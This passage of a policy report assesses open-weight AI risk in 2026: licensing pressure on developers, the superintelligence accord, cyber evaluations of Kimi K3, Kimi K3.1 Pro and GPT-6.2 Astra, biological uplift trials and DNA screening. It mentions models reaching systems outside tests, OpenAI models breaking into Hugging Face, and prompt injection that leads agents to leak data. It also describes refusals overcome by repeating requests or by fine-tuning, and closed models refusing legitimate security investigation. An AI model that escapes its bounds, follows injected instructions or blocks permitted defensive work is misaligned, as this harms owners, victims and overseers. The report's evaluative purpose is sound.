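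The case for calling the framework licensing rests on what might happen to a company that declines. Developers saw the Commerce Department shut down Anthropic's best products without warning or public explanation. Anthropic got them back after promising, among other things, to work with officials on future releases, and the department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic doesn't. OpenAI narrowed access to GPT-5.6 after a request. A person familiar with the framework told Axios that it relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and after June they had another reason to want that. Many also hope to sell to the government, which Trump told in a June 5 national security memorandum to adopt the most advanced models.

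Some evidence points the other way. The letter to Anthropic came before the framework existed, so it was not a penalty for refusing a review. Anthropic already had a testing agreement with CAISI, which did not protect it. The controls came after the company had deployed the models, whereas licensing would have stopped the models earlier. Thierer made his charge within days of the August meeting, before the framework had any record to judge.

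Most likely, large closed developers now feel pressure to take part, although the law does not require it, and would take a risk by refusing. Commitments like Anthropic's come close to licensing for the company that made them, but calling the whole scheme "licensing" is an overstatement unless officials start using it to delay or block models. The secrecy makes this difficult to check, because a company that held back a model at the government's request might never say so.

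The claim fails more clearly for open-weight developers, who have no review to pass because officials have left them out. If officials added open models, developers would face a review, and officials would have to apply any pressure before publication because there would be nothing to suspend afterwards.

### The September accord and the renaming order

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They had reason to show they were acting, because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which their models reached systems outside a test. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

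- Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. These should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and stop the model from getting into other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same controls.
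- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal duties, though it acknowledges that governments may eventually want to write its measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

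Unlike the August framework, the accord asks for controls on biological and chemical risks as well as hacking. It could also apply to open-weight models, since its signatories include Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, which all publish weights. But its first layer assumes that a company can monitor a model in use, which it cannot do for downloaded copies. Outside auditors could help most by testing open models before release, including versions fine-tuned to remove their safeguards. Neither Mascellino nor Basu describes a term requiring such tests. Moonshot, Alibaba and the other Chinese developers did not sign.

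On the same day, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) described the order as "ushering in" super intelligence. The new name does not change which systems the law covers. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, the new term means whatever US law already defines as artificial intelligence, and existing rules, contracts and grants keep the old wording. The main practical consequence for open-weight models is that a future order on them may use the new term.

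A change in the legal definition could matter more. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and consider whether it should replace the statutory one. If Congress adopted a new definition, every law that refers to the old one could cover more or fewer systems. The deadline was November 28, 2026, and it is unclear whether Kratsios met it. Until Congress acts, the existing definition applies.

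## Evidence on cyber misuse of open-weight models

Open-weight models became much better at hacking during 2026, though they still trail the best closed ones. In July, government testers in the United States and Britain found Moonshot's Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models. In December, the British testers found that Kimi K3's successor matched a closed model from June, but by then OpenAI's newest models had broken into a much harder simulated network. Evidence of real attacks is weaker than evidence from tests, because nobody can see what people do with a model on a private machine. Defenders use open-weight models too, as Hugging Face did after the break-in of July 2026.

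### The joint evaluation of Kimi K3

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on July 23, 2026, a week after Moonshot launched the model and shortly before the company was due to publish the weights. The assessment compares Kimi K3 with unnamed leading American closed models and with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight model at hacking.

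One of the two tests was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The test uses 41 recent flaws and gives credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, puts the average for the leading American models at 76%. The most serious outcome is running code of the attacker's choice on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 achieved this with none of the 41 flaws, while the leading American models achieved it with 20 on average.

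The other test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and works alone. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven.

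One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. Even a low rate could be useful to an attacker who can keep trying. At 10% per attempt, ten attempts would give about a 65% chance of at least one success. But that assumes failed attempts don't hinder later ones, and on a real network they can set off alarms. The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, and its builders made sure there was a route through it. The testers concluded only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself when someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

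They also called the results preliminary. Because of Kimi K3's hosting arrangements, they ran only some of their usual tests, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability depends on ExploitBench alone.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, reached similar conclusions. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported that Kimi K3 recovered from failed approaches during long attacks, where GLM-5.2 had often stalled early. However, Kimi K3 had no verified success on FrontierCyber, a set of tasks that involve finding new flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* later reported that OpenAI's closed model solved 63% of the easy tasks in that set, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top "Elite" group.

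The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. Closed models often refuse to write attack code, so a developer that trains on their answers would collect few good examples of it. This is plausible, but the evaluation did not test it.

### Capability and compliance

A model helps an attacker only if it can do the work and complies when asked. CAISI measured both capability and compliance in DeepSeek's models in 2025, and one set of results suggested a higher risk of misuse while the other suggested a lower one.

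In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek's models trailed most in software engineering and cybersecurity. But when testers used jailbreaks, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky*.

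The compliance figures are a good guide to what an unskilled person gets from a freshly downloaded model. They matter less for a determined attacker, who can remove a model's refusals with a little fine-tuning. The American group included gpt-oss, whose weights are public, so an attacker could remove its refusals as well. When AISI tested DeepSeek's newer V4-Pro in 2026, the model occasionally refused a task, but the testers overcame these refusals by repeating the request a few times.

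The same problem affects comparisons with closed models. CAISI and AISI switched off the American models' safeguards to compare their capabilities with Kimi K3's. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. With safeguards off, the American models were better at hacking than Kimi K3, but a criminal with an ordinary subscription would not have got the same help from them.

CAISI also found that one DeepSeek model was 12 times as likely as American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material it was working on. Such instructions could make an AI agent send its owner's data to a stranger. This weakness is a reason for businesses to be careful about using the model, but it doesn't make the model a better tool for attackers.

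Later evaluations found that Chinese open models were improving but still behind the frontier. In November 2025, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. In April 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier across a range of subjects. DeepSeek's model scored 32% on 285 hacking puzzles, against 46% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, according to Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026). CAISI estimated the DeepSeek score from a subset of the puzzles. Some developers complained that CAISI's choice of unpublished benchmarks was unfair to the model.

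### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the closed frontier

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, and published the weights in November. According to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company made the model by giving Kimi K3 much more post-training, the stage in which a model practises tasks after learning from general data. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot said it had cut hacking data before releasing the weights.

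The model was still good at hacking. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, compares it with Anthropic's closed model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger security than The Last Ones. No open-weight model had performed this well before. One of the networks, called Doing Life, follows basic security guidance, with antivirus software on every machine and weaker login methods switched off. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A difference of one run is too small to show which model is better.

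In *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, Faisal (2026) gives a cost of about $42 per successful run. If that figure excludes failed runs, and they cost about the same, each break-in would cost around $140. AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards disabled and Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot released it, and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing. Cutting the hacking data may have weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro, but not enough to keep it below Mythos 5. This fits Casper and colleagues' expectation that filtering training data would work less well for hacking than for biology.

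Neither model completed Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of OpenAI's newest models broke into it in every completed run, without human help, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, and that its fastest run took just over five hours and $50.

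| Simulated network | Security | Best open-weight result | Closed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weak, with a deliberate way in | Kimi K3: 1 of 10 | Most reliable model in earlier tests: 7 of 10 |
| Doing Life | Basic good practice | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 3 of 10 | Claude Mythos 5: 2 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Hardened, no deliberate way in | Kimi K3.1 Pro: no completed attack | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 |

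Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Its perfect score therefore does not mean that it could break into any company. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same network, so the newer models had clearly improved.

### The lag behind closed models

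AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts open models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI measures the lag by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and counting the months between their releases.

The lower estimate of the lag comes from 70 separate tasks, ranging from those suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge to those suited to a specialist with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on them as the best closed models from February. The higher estimate comes from simulated networks. On one of these, The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI trusts the lower estimate more because it tested the models on only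 a few networks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

CAISI estimated a longer lag, eight months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but its estimate covers more than hacking. In AISI's own tests, the same model was about five months behind on separate tasks and more than seven months behind on The Last Ones. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* used outside data to estimate a lag of four to eight months in general ability.

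The results for Kimi K3.1 Pro suggest that the lag has held. Moonshot launched the model between four and five months after Mythos 5 and published its weights about two weeks later. AISI had warned in July that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that closed models made in the spring, but at least one open model had done so by the autumn.

A lag in months doesn't show how much weaker the open models are. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated that, as of February 2026, the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate:

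closed model's task length ÷ open model's task length = 2^(lag in months ÷ 4.7)

If the best open model lags the best closed one by four months, the closed model can complete tasks 1.8 times as long. If the lag is seven months, it can complete tasks 2.8 times as long. So if the best closed model could complete a ten-hour task, the best open one could complete a task of about 3.6 to 5.5 hours.

AISI's previous estimate, from November 2025, was a doubling every eight months. Combined with the lag of 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for most of that year, this puts the ratio at 1.7 to 2.4. The rough comparison suggests that open models did not get closer in ability even though the lag got shorter. All models were improving faster, so each month of lag represented a bigger difference.

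The lag is the time defenders have to prepare before attackers can get a given level of hacking ability without safeguards. It can be shorter than the average. AISI reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, and Kimi K3 completed it once in July, though far less reliably than the best closed models. If the usual lag holds, an open model as good as GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, would arrive between March and June 2027. The new limits on Chinese developers' access to chips could delay it.

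A few months may be enough for a software company to find and fix flaws in its own product, but probably not for a hospital that has to replace old equipment. The time also helps only defenders who can use the closed model or get patches from someone who can.

Attackers may also be able to afford more attempts with open models. AISI estimated from advertised prices that a full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was much less capable on those networks, but someone could run it against dozens of targets for the cost of one Opus run.

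### Recorded attacks

One of the clearest cases is LAMEHUG, malicious software that attackers emailed to Ukrainian officials. Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described it in July 2025. The program sent written requests to one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models and ran the commands it got back. The evidence that the attackers used Qwen is strong because the program's code names the model. CERT-UA attributed the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a group linked to Russian military intelligence.

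Qwen probably added little to that attack. It produced commands for collecting files and information about the computer, which a competent programmer could have written in advance. The attackers also ran the model through Hugging Face, which could have cut them off. They would have avoided that risk by hosting the model themselves.

Another well-known case was a research prototype rather than an attack. In August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had found ransomware, software that locks a victim's files for payment, that used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. Researchers at New York University then said they had built it. NTIA's example from 2024 is weaker evidence because it is uncertain whether Llama 2 helped attackers download login details.

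Closed models are probably overrepresented among the known cases because their developers can see suspicious accounts and publish what they find. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude against about 30 organizations. Developers can't report misuse in this way when someone runs a model on a private machine. But attackers may also prefer closed models because those models are better, so there may not be many unnoticed attacks using open-weight models.

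The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models shows how hard it is to identify a model from the outside. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it did not know whether the attacker had used a jailbroken closed model or an open-weight one. OpenAI later identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released (Fortune, 2026). It could do so because it was running them. If somebody had used a downloaded model, its identity might not have been confirmed.

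### Open models in defence

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms that the company's staff switched to GLM-5.2 because closed models' safeguards, which could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, blocked their work. AI had also helped detect the intrusion by sorting through security alerts.

The company later named the closed models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and said they "refused a large part of that work", according to Fortune. Hugging Face has an interest in the story, since its business depends on people sharing open models. However, its account is specific, and it wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

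A security specialist at Suzu Labs described the same problem to SC Media, saying he still used the older Opus 4.6 because newer models' safeguards increasingly blocked legitimate analysis. David Sacks made a stronger claim, reported by SiliconANGLE (2026), that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused. Sacks was arguing against limits on AI models at the time, and a first-hand account from whoever fixed the bugs would be better evidence.

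Closed developers could partly solve this problem by checking who the investigators are and relaxing the safeguards for them. That would not help with confidentiality, since the investigators would still be sending sensitive records to another company. Hugging Face advises other organizations to prepare for an attack by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves.

Many organizations can't run the strongest open models on their own hardware. Even if each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights takes only half a byte, the model needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary server has. A small hospital would have to use a weaker model or pay a hosting provider, which would mean sending its data outside the hospital. Many attackers face the same limit. If they rent a hosted copy, the provider could notice them, but a state or a large criminal group could afford its own machines.

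### Marginal risk of the newest models

The newest open models are clearly more capable than earlier ones. Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 on every test that CAISI and AISI reported for both, and Kimi K3.1 Pro can sometimes break into a simulated network that follows basic security guidance.

The marginal risk compared with closed models is less certain. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 when Mythos 5's safeguards were off, but the public normally gets closed models with safeguards on. If those safeguards work well, Moonshot has given many people a level of hacking ability they could not get before, and the marginal risk is considerable. If attackers can easily get past them, the open model adds much less risk. The June dispute over Anthropic's models was partly about this.

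None of these tests compared people using an open model with similar people using ordinary hacking tools. A skilled team probably gains some speed but could have done much of the work without the model. Someone with little skill may gain more, because the model can carry out a long attack by itself. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the evidence is strongest for small organizations where nobody is watching for intruders.

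In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of open models finding software flaws as low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not help attackers more than defenders. The first assumption now holds only partly. Selected companies get the strongest closed models early, but for much of its investigation, Hugging Face could not use the closed models it tried. The tests don't settle the second assumption, because they measure attacks and not how quickly defenders can use the same models to fix flaws. The low rating is no longer reliable for poorly defended networks. For well-defended ones, there is still little evidence that open-weight models add much risk. A better test would give one group of people Kimi K3.1 Pro, a similar group a closed model with its safeguards on, and a third ordinary tools, then have each group attack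 a network that people are defending.

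## Evidence on biological misuse and the screening of DNA orders

The best laboratory trial did not show that AI models from 2025 enabled untrained people to do the work behind making a virus, but it was too small to rule out a useful amount of help. It tested general language models, which might guide a novice. Researchers know much less about specialised models trained on DNA or protein sequences, which might help an expert design something new. Developers can leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. This is harder to undo than training the model to refuse requests, but the model can still use that material if someone supplies it later. Governments can also require companies to check orders for synthetic DNA, which works whichever model the customer used. Trump ordered a new screening policy in May 2025 and the White House issued it in November 2026, but it binds only people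 and organisations that take federal research money.

### A laboratory trial with novices

By early 2025, language models were outscoring specialists on written biology tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But a person with a good written answer still has to do the lab work, and a beginner may not know what to ask.

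*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless, and researchers use it in gene therapy. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and they had to choose their own materials from a stock list that included irrelevant items. The people judging the results didn't know who had used AI.

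Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was larger and statistically significant. The AI group also finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner.

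The trial had too few successes to estimate the size of any effect precisely. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the data are compatible with ratios from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

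Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the fact and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They also broke the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. The models seem to have helped people start the tasks and get further in them, but seldom helped them finish.

The trial included no open-weight models but is unusually relevant to them. The control group had internet access, so the comparison measures marginal risk over existing tools, which most studies don't measure. A frontier model with its filters off is also a fair stand-in for an open model of similar ability with its refusals removed. Since open models trail closed ones by months, the result probably applies better to the open models of early or mid-2026 than to those available in December.

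The study made the work easier than it would be for an attacker acting alone. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and let participants do the steps separately, without having to combine them into one project. But participants could not study outside the sessions, and a determined group might have more than the study's eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

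### Why the models helped so little

One explanation is that the work requires tacit knowledge, which people acquire only through hands-on practice. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if they needed to see a technique performed. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, better models may not change much.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found another cause in the participants' conversations and notebooks. Their team, from the research groups SecureBio and RAND, looked at a task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them. Choosing the pieces takes no manual skill, so a language model ought to be good at it.

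By a new count, only 29 participants in the AI group began the hands-on stage with a plan that could have worked. The original analysis counted 56 as having requested the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong pieces and then used those. Twelve participants completed the task, which is 41% of the 29 but only 21% of the 56. The original count therefore made more of the failures look like failures of technique. The 29 may have been more capable than the rest, so 41% of the whole group might not have succeeded even with correct advice.

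The mid-2025 models often gave bad advice, especially when questions were poorly written. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered, and they think a new trial could find a larger effect. But their work is a reanalysis, and better advice on one step may not lead more people to finish.

Studies done entirely on computers already show large effects. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not using them as effectively as they could. The contrast with the laboratory trial is the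 main reason to distrust a high score on a written test as a measure of danger. It is also a reason to expect the laboratory result to change if people get better at using the models and the models get better at the parts of the work that aren't done by hand.

Repeating the trial with current models would settle more than further argument about the old data, but it would take time. The first trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold improvement. This is an opinion about an event with very few precedents, so the direction of their estimate deserves more weight than its size.

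### Worst-case fine-tuning before release

Testing an open-weight model only in the form its developer releases reveals little about what it could do after others modify it. OpenAI tried to address this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology, as a well-resourced attacker might, and gave it web browsing (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They did the same for hacking.

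OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that a hostile developer could not bring the larger model up to "High" capability, even with OpenAI's own training methods. OpenAI thinks a model at that level could give novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. The modified model did worse than o3, a closed model that was also below the High level.

OpenAI also asked whether releasing gpt-oss would advance the biological abilities of open models. On most tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add marginally to these abilities but would not advance them substantially, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

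Together with the laboratory trial, this is fairly reassuring about gpt-oss, because the modified model was weaker than o3, one of the models that made no significant difference to the novices. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and it ran the tests on computers. The second question also has the weakness that NTIA saw in comparisons with models already in circulation. Finally, the study estimated a worst case for 2025, and someone fine-tuning the same weights today can use better methods, better data and outputs from stronger models.

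The method is more useful than the particular result because other developers could modify their own models in this way before release, or an outside tester could do it for them if given the weights early enough. The method is much harder to reproduce for a model with trillions of parameters, since fine-tuning one takes a large computing cluster.

There is less comparable biological evidence on later open models. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers an open-weight model that Meta made for programming. The model scored no higher than open models of similar ability on two tests, which covered spotting errors in laboratory procedures and routine work with genetic sequences. This comparison doesn't show what people could do with any of these models. The joint American and British assessment of Kimi K3, the most prominent open release of the summer, dealt only with hacking.

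### Filtering the training data

If a developer filters documents about dangerous biology out of the training data, the model won't know the subject even if someone later removes its refusals. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in "Deep Ignorance" by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on text about biological threats for as many as 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards added after training had withstood. Filtering did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities.

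By the usual rule of thumb, fine-tuning a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, which is little compute. The text is harder to get, because an attacker would need roughly 2,000 long books' worth of relevant material to match the test. Filtering therefore adds work mostly by making people collect data, and there would be less work for everyone if one person assembled a good collection and posted it.

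O'Brien and colleagues point out that filtering leaves a large gap, because a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool. Today's models routinely search the web and read long documents, so a model that never learned a subject in training may still be able to work with a paper about it. The researchers present filtering as one of several safeguards.

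The filtered models were also small. A model hundreds of times larger might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology, which no developer would want to remove because medical researchers need it. One team found filtering ineffective on gpt-oss, so the result from the small models may not carry over to every model and method. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it cannot change weights that are already public.

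### Models trained on biological sequences

A genomic language model learns from DNA much as a chatbot learns from text. It learns to predict the next of the four chemical letters in a long sequence, and so picks up patterns that hold across many organisms. Researchers use such models to estimate what a mutation does or to propose new sequences. The models don't explain laboratory work to a beginner, and their output is of little use to someone who can't judge and test it. The worry is that an expert could use them to do something no publication describes.

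Evo 2 is among the best-known open DNA models, with versions of up to 40 billion parameters. Its training data comes from all domains of life, but its developers left out viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms. The data does include viruses that infect bacteria, so accounts that describe it as containing no viral genomes, such as *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (2025), are too broad.

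If a model memorises its training data, leaving a sequence out of that data prevents the model from leaking it. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) investigates whether an outsider can get Evo 2 to reproduce its training sequences by prompting it with short openings. It reports 304 trials on viruses that infect bacteria and on plasmids, which are small loops of DNA.

But as with text models, a user can train an open model on the data its developers left out. Early work with Evo 2 suggests that fine-tuning restores some of the missing ability to make predictions about viruses. This is far from showing that anyone could design a working pathogen, which would take laboratory testing at every stage. Leaving data out therefore delays a user rather than stopping them, and the length of the delay depends on their skill and the data they can find.

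Policy made for chatbots fits biological AI models badly. These models are often small, so Biden's lower computing threshold for biological models could miss them, and nobody can test them by asking dangerous questions and counting refusals. University groups make many of them and publish the weights as a normal part of science. Trials with novices don't measure the risk from these models, because the people who could misuse them already have training. Nobody has published a laboratory trial with experts on the scale of Hong and colleagues' trial, so the evidence is weakest for experts, who need the least help.

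### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories commonly order custom-made DNA from companies. These companies can check the sequence against a list of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and check who the customer is. If something looks wrong, they can ask questions, refuse the order or report it.

Screening of DNA orders works the same way whether the customer got help from a closed chatbot, a fine-tuned copy of Kimi K3 or a textbook. Even someone who runs a downloaded model on a private machine may still need a supplier for the DNA, so screening is one of the few controls that remain just as effective after a developer publishes weights. NTIA suggested this sort of control on materials in 2024 as an alternative to restricting models.

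AI could weaken the screening of DNA orders by redesigning a dangerous protein so that its sequence no longer resembles anything on the list of known threats. Horvitz (2026) reports in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* that four recently updated screening programs performed well on such redesigns, though two of them did so only after further upgrades. Horvitz calls for new approaches before the design tools improve.

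The federal government first issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010. Biden's 2023 order on AI gave it some force. Under that order, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released a framework in April 2024 to encourage "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable screening mechanisms" (OSTP, 2024). Anyone receiving federal money for life sciences research would have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed the framework. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, suppliers had to screen each stretch of 200 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, a requirement due to change in October 2026.

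Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the framework existed separately as a condition of grants. His Executive Order 14292 of May 5, 2025, on the safety and security of biological research, gave the science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* notes that the order also called for a means of enforcement. The order set a separate 120-day deadline for the policy on dual-use research, which could serve both peaceful and harmful ends.

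Both deadlines passed. The health department's page, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, said that agencies would revise or replace the framework and promised an update. According to Legis1 (2026), the Congressional Research Service still could not determine in July 2026 whether the science office had completed either task. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) says the May order countermanded Biden's funding requirements and left the way forward uncertain. The order was intended to strengthen screening, but for about 18 months it had made it less clear what suppliers and laboratories had to do.

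The White House announced a policy on high-risk life sciences research in July 2026. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the policy is based partly on the idea that some categories of research are too risky to pursue. The screening policy did not come until November.

### The November 2026 policy

On November 5, 2026, 15 months after the deadline, the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. It takes effect in stages and will be fully in force in October 2027. The comparison below draws mainly on *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological security.

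| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order behind it | Biden's 14110 | Trump's 14292 |
| Who must comply | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | The same, including subrecipients |
| What suppliers screen | Each 200-nucleotide stretch, with changes due in October 2026 | Every order of 50 nucleotides or more |
| Who checks the screening | Mostly the suppliers themselves | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
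| Benchtop machines that make DNA | Controls on sale | New machines must also refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions offline |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Verified screeners also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities |

Suppliers must also keep records for at least eight years. The penalties apply to buyers. A grant recipient who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for further funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government.

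王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports specialists' reactions to the new US rules on synthetic DNA, as collected by the journal *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed it, but found some of the wording vague and saw a possible way around the minimum length. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the requirement for benchtop machines covers only new ones. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back the many older machines already in laboratories, but does not require it. She added that people can alter DNA without ordering it, and that vaccines and hospital preparedness also deserve more money.

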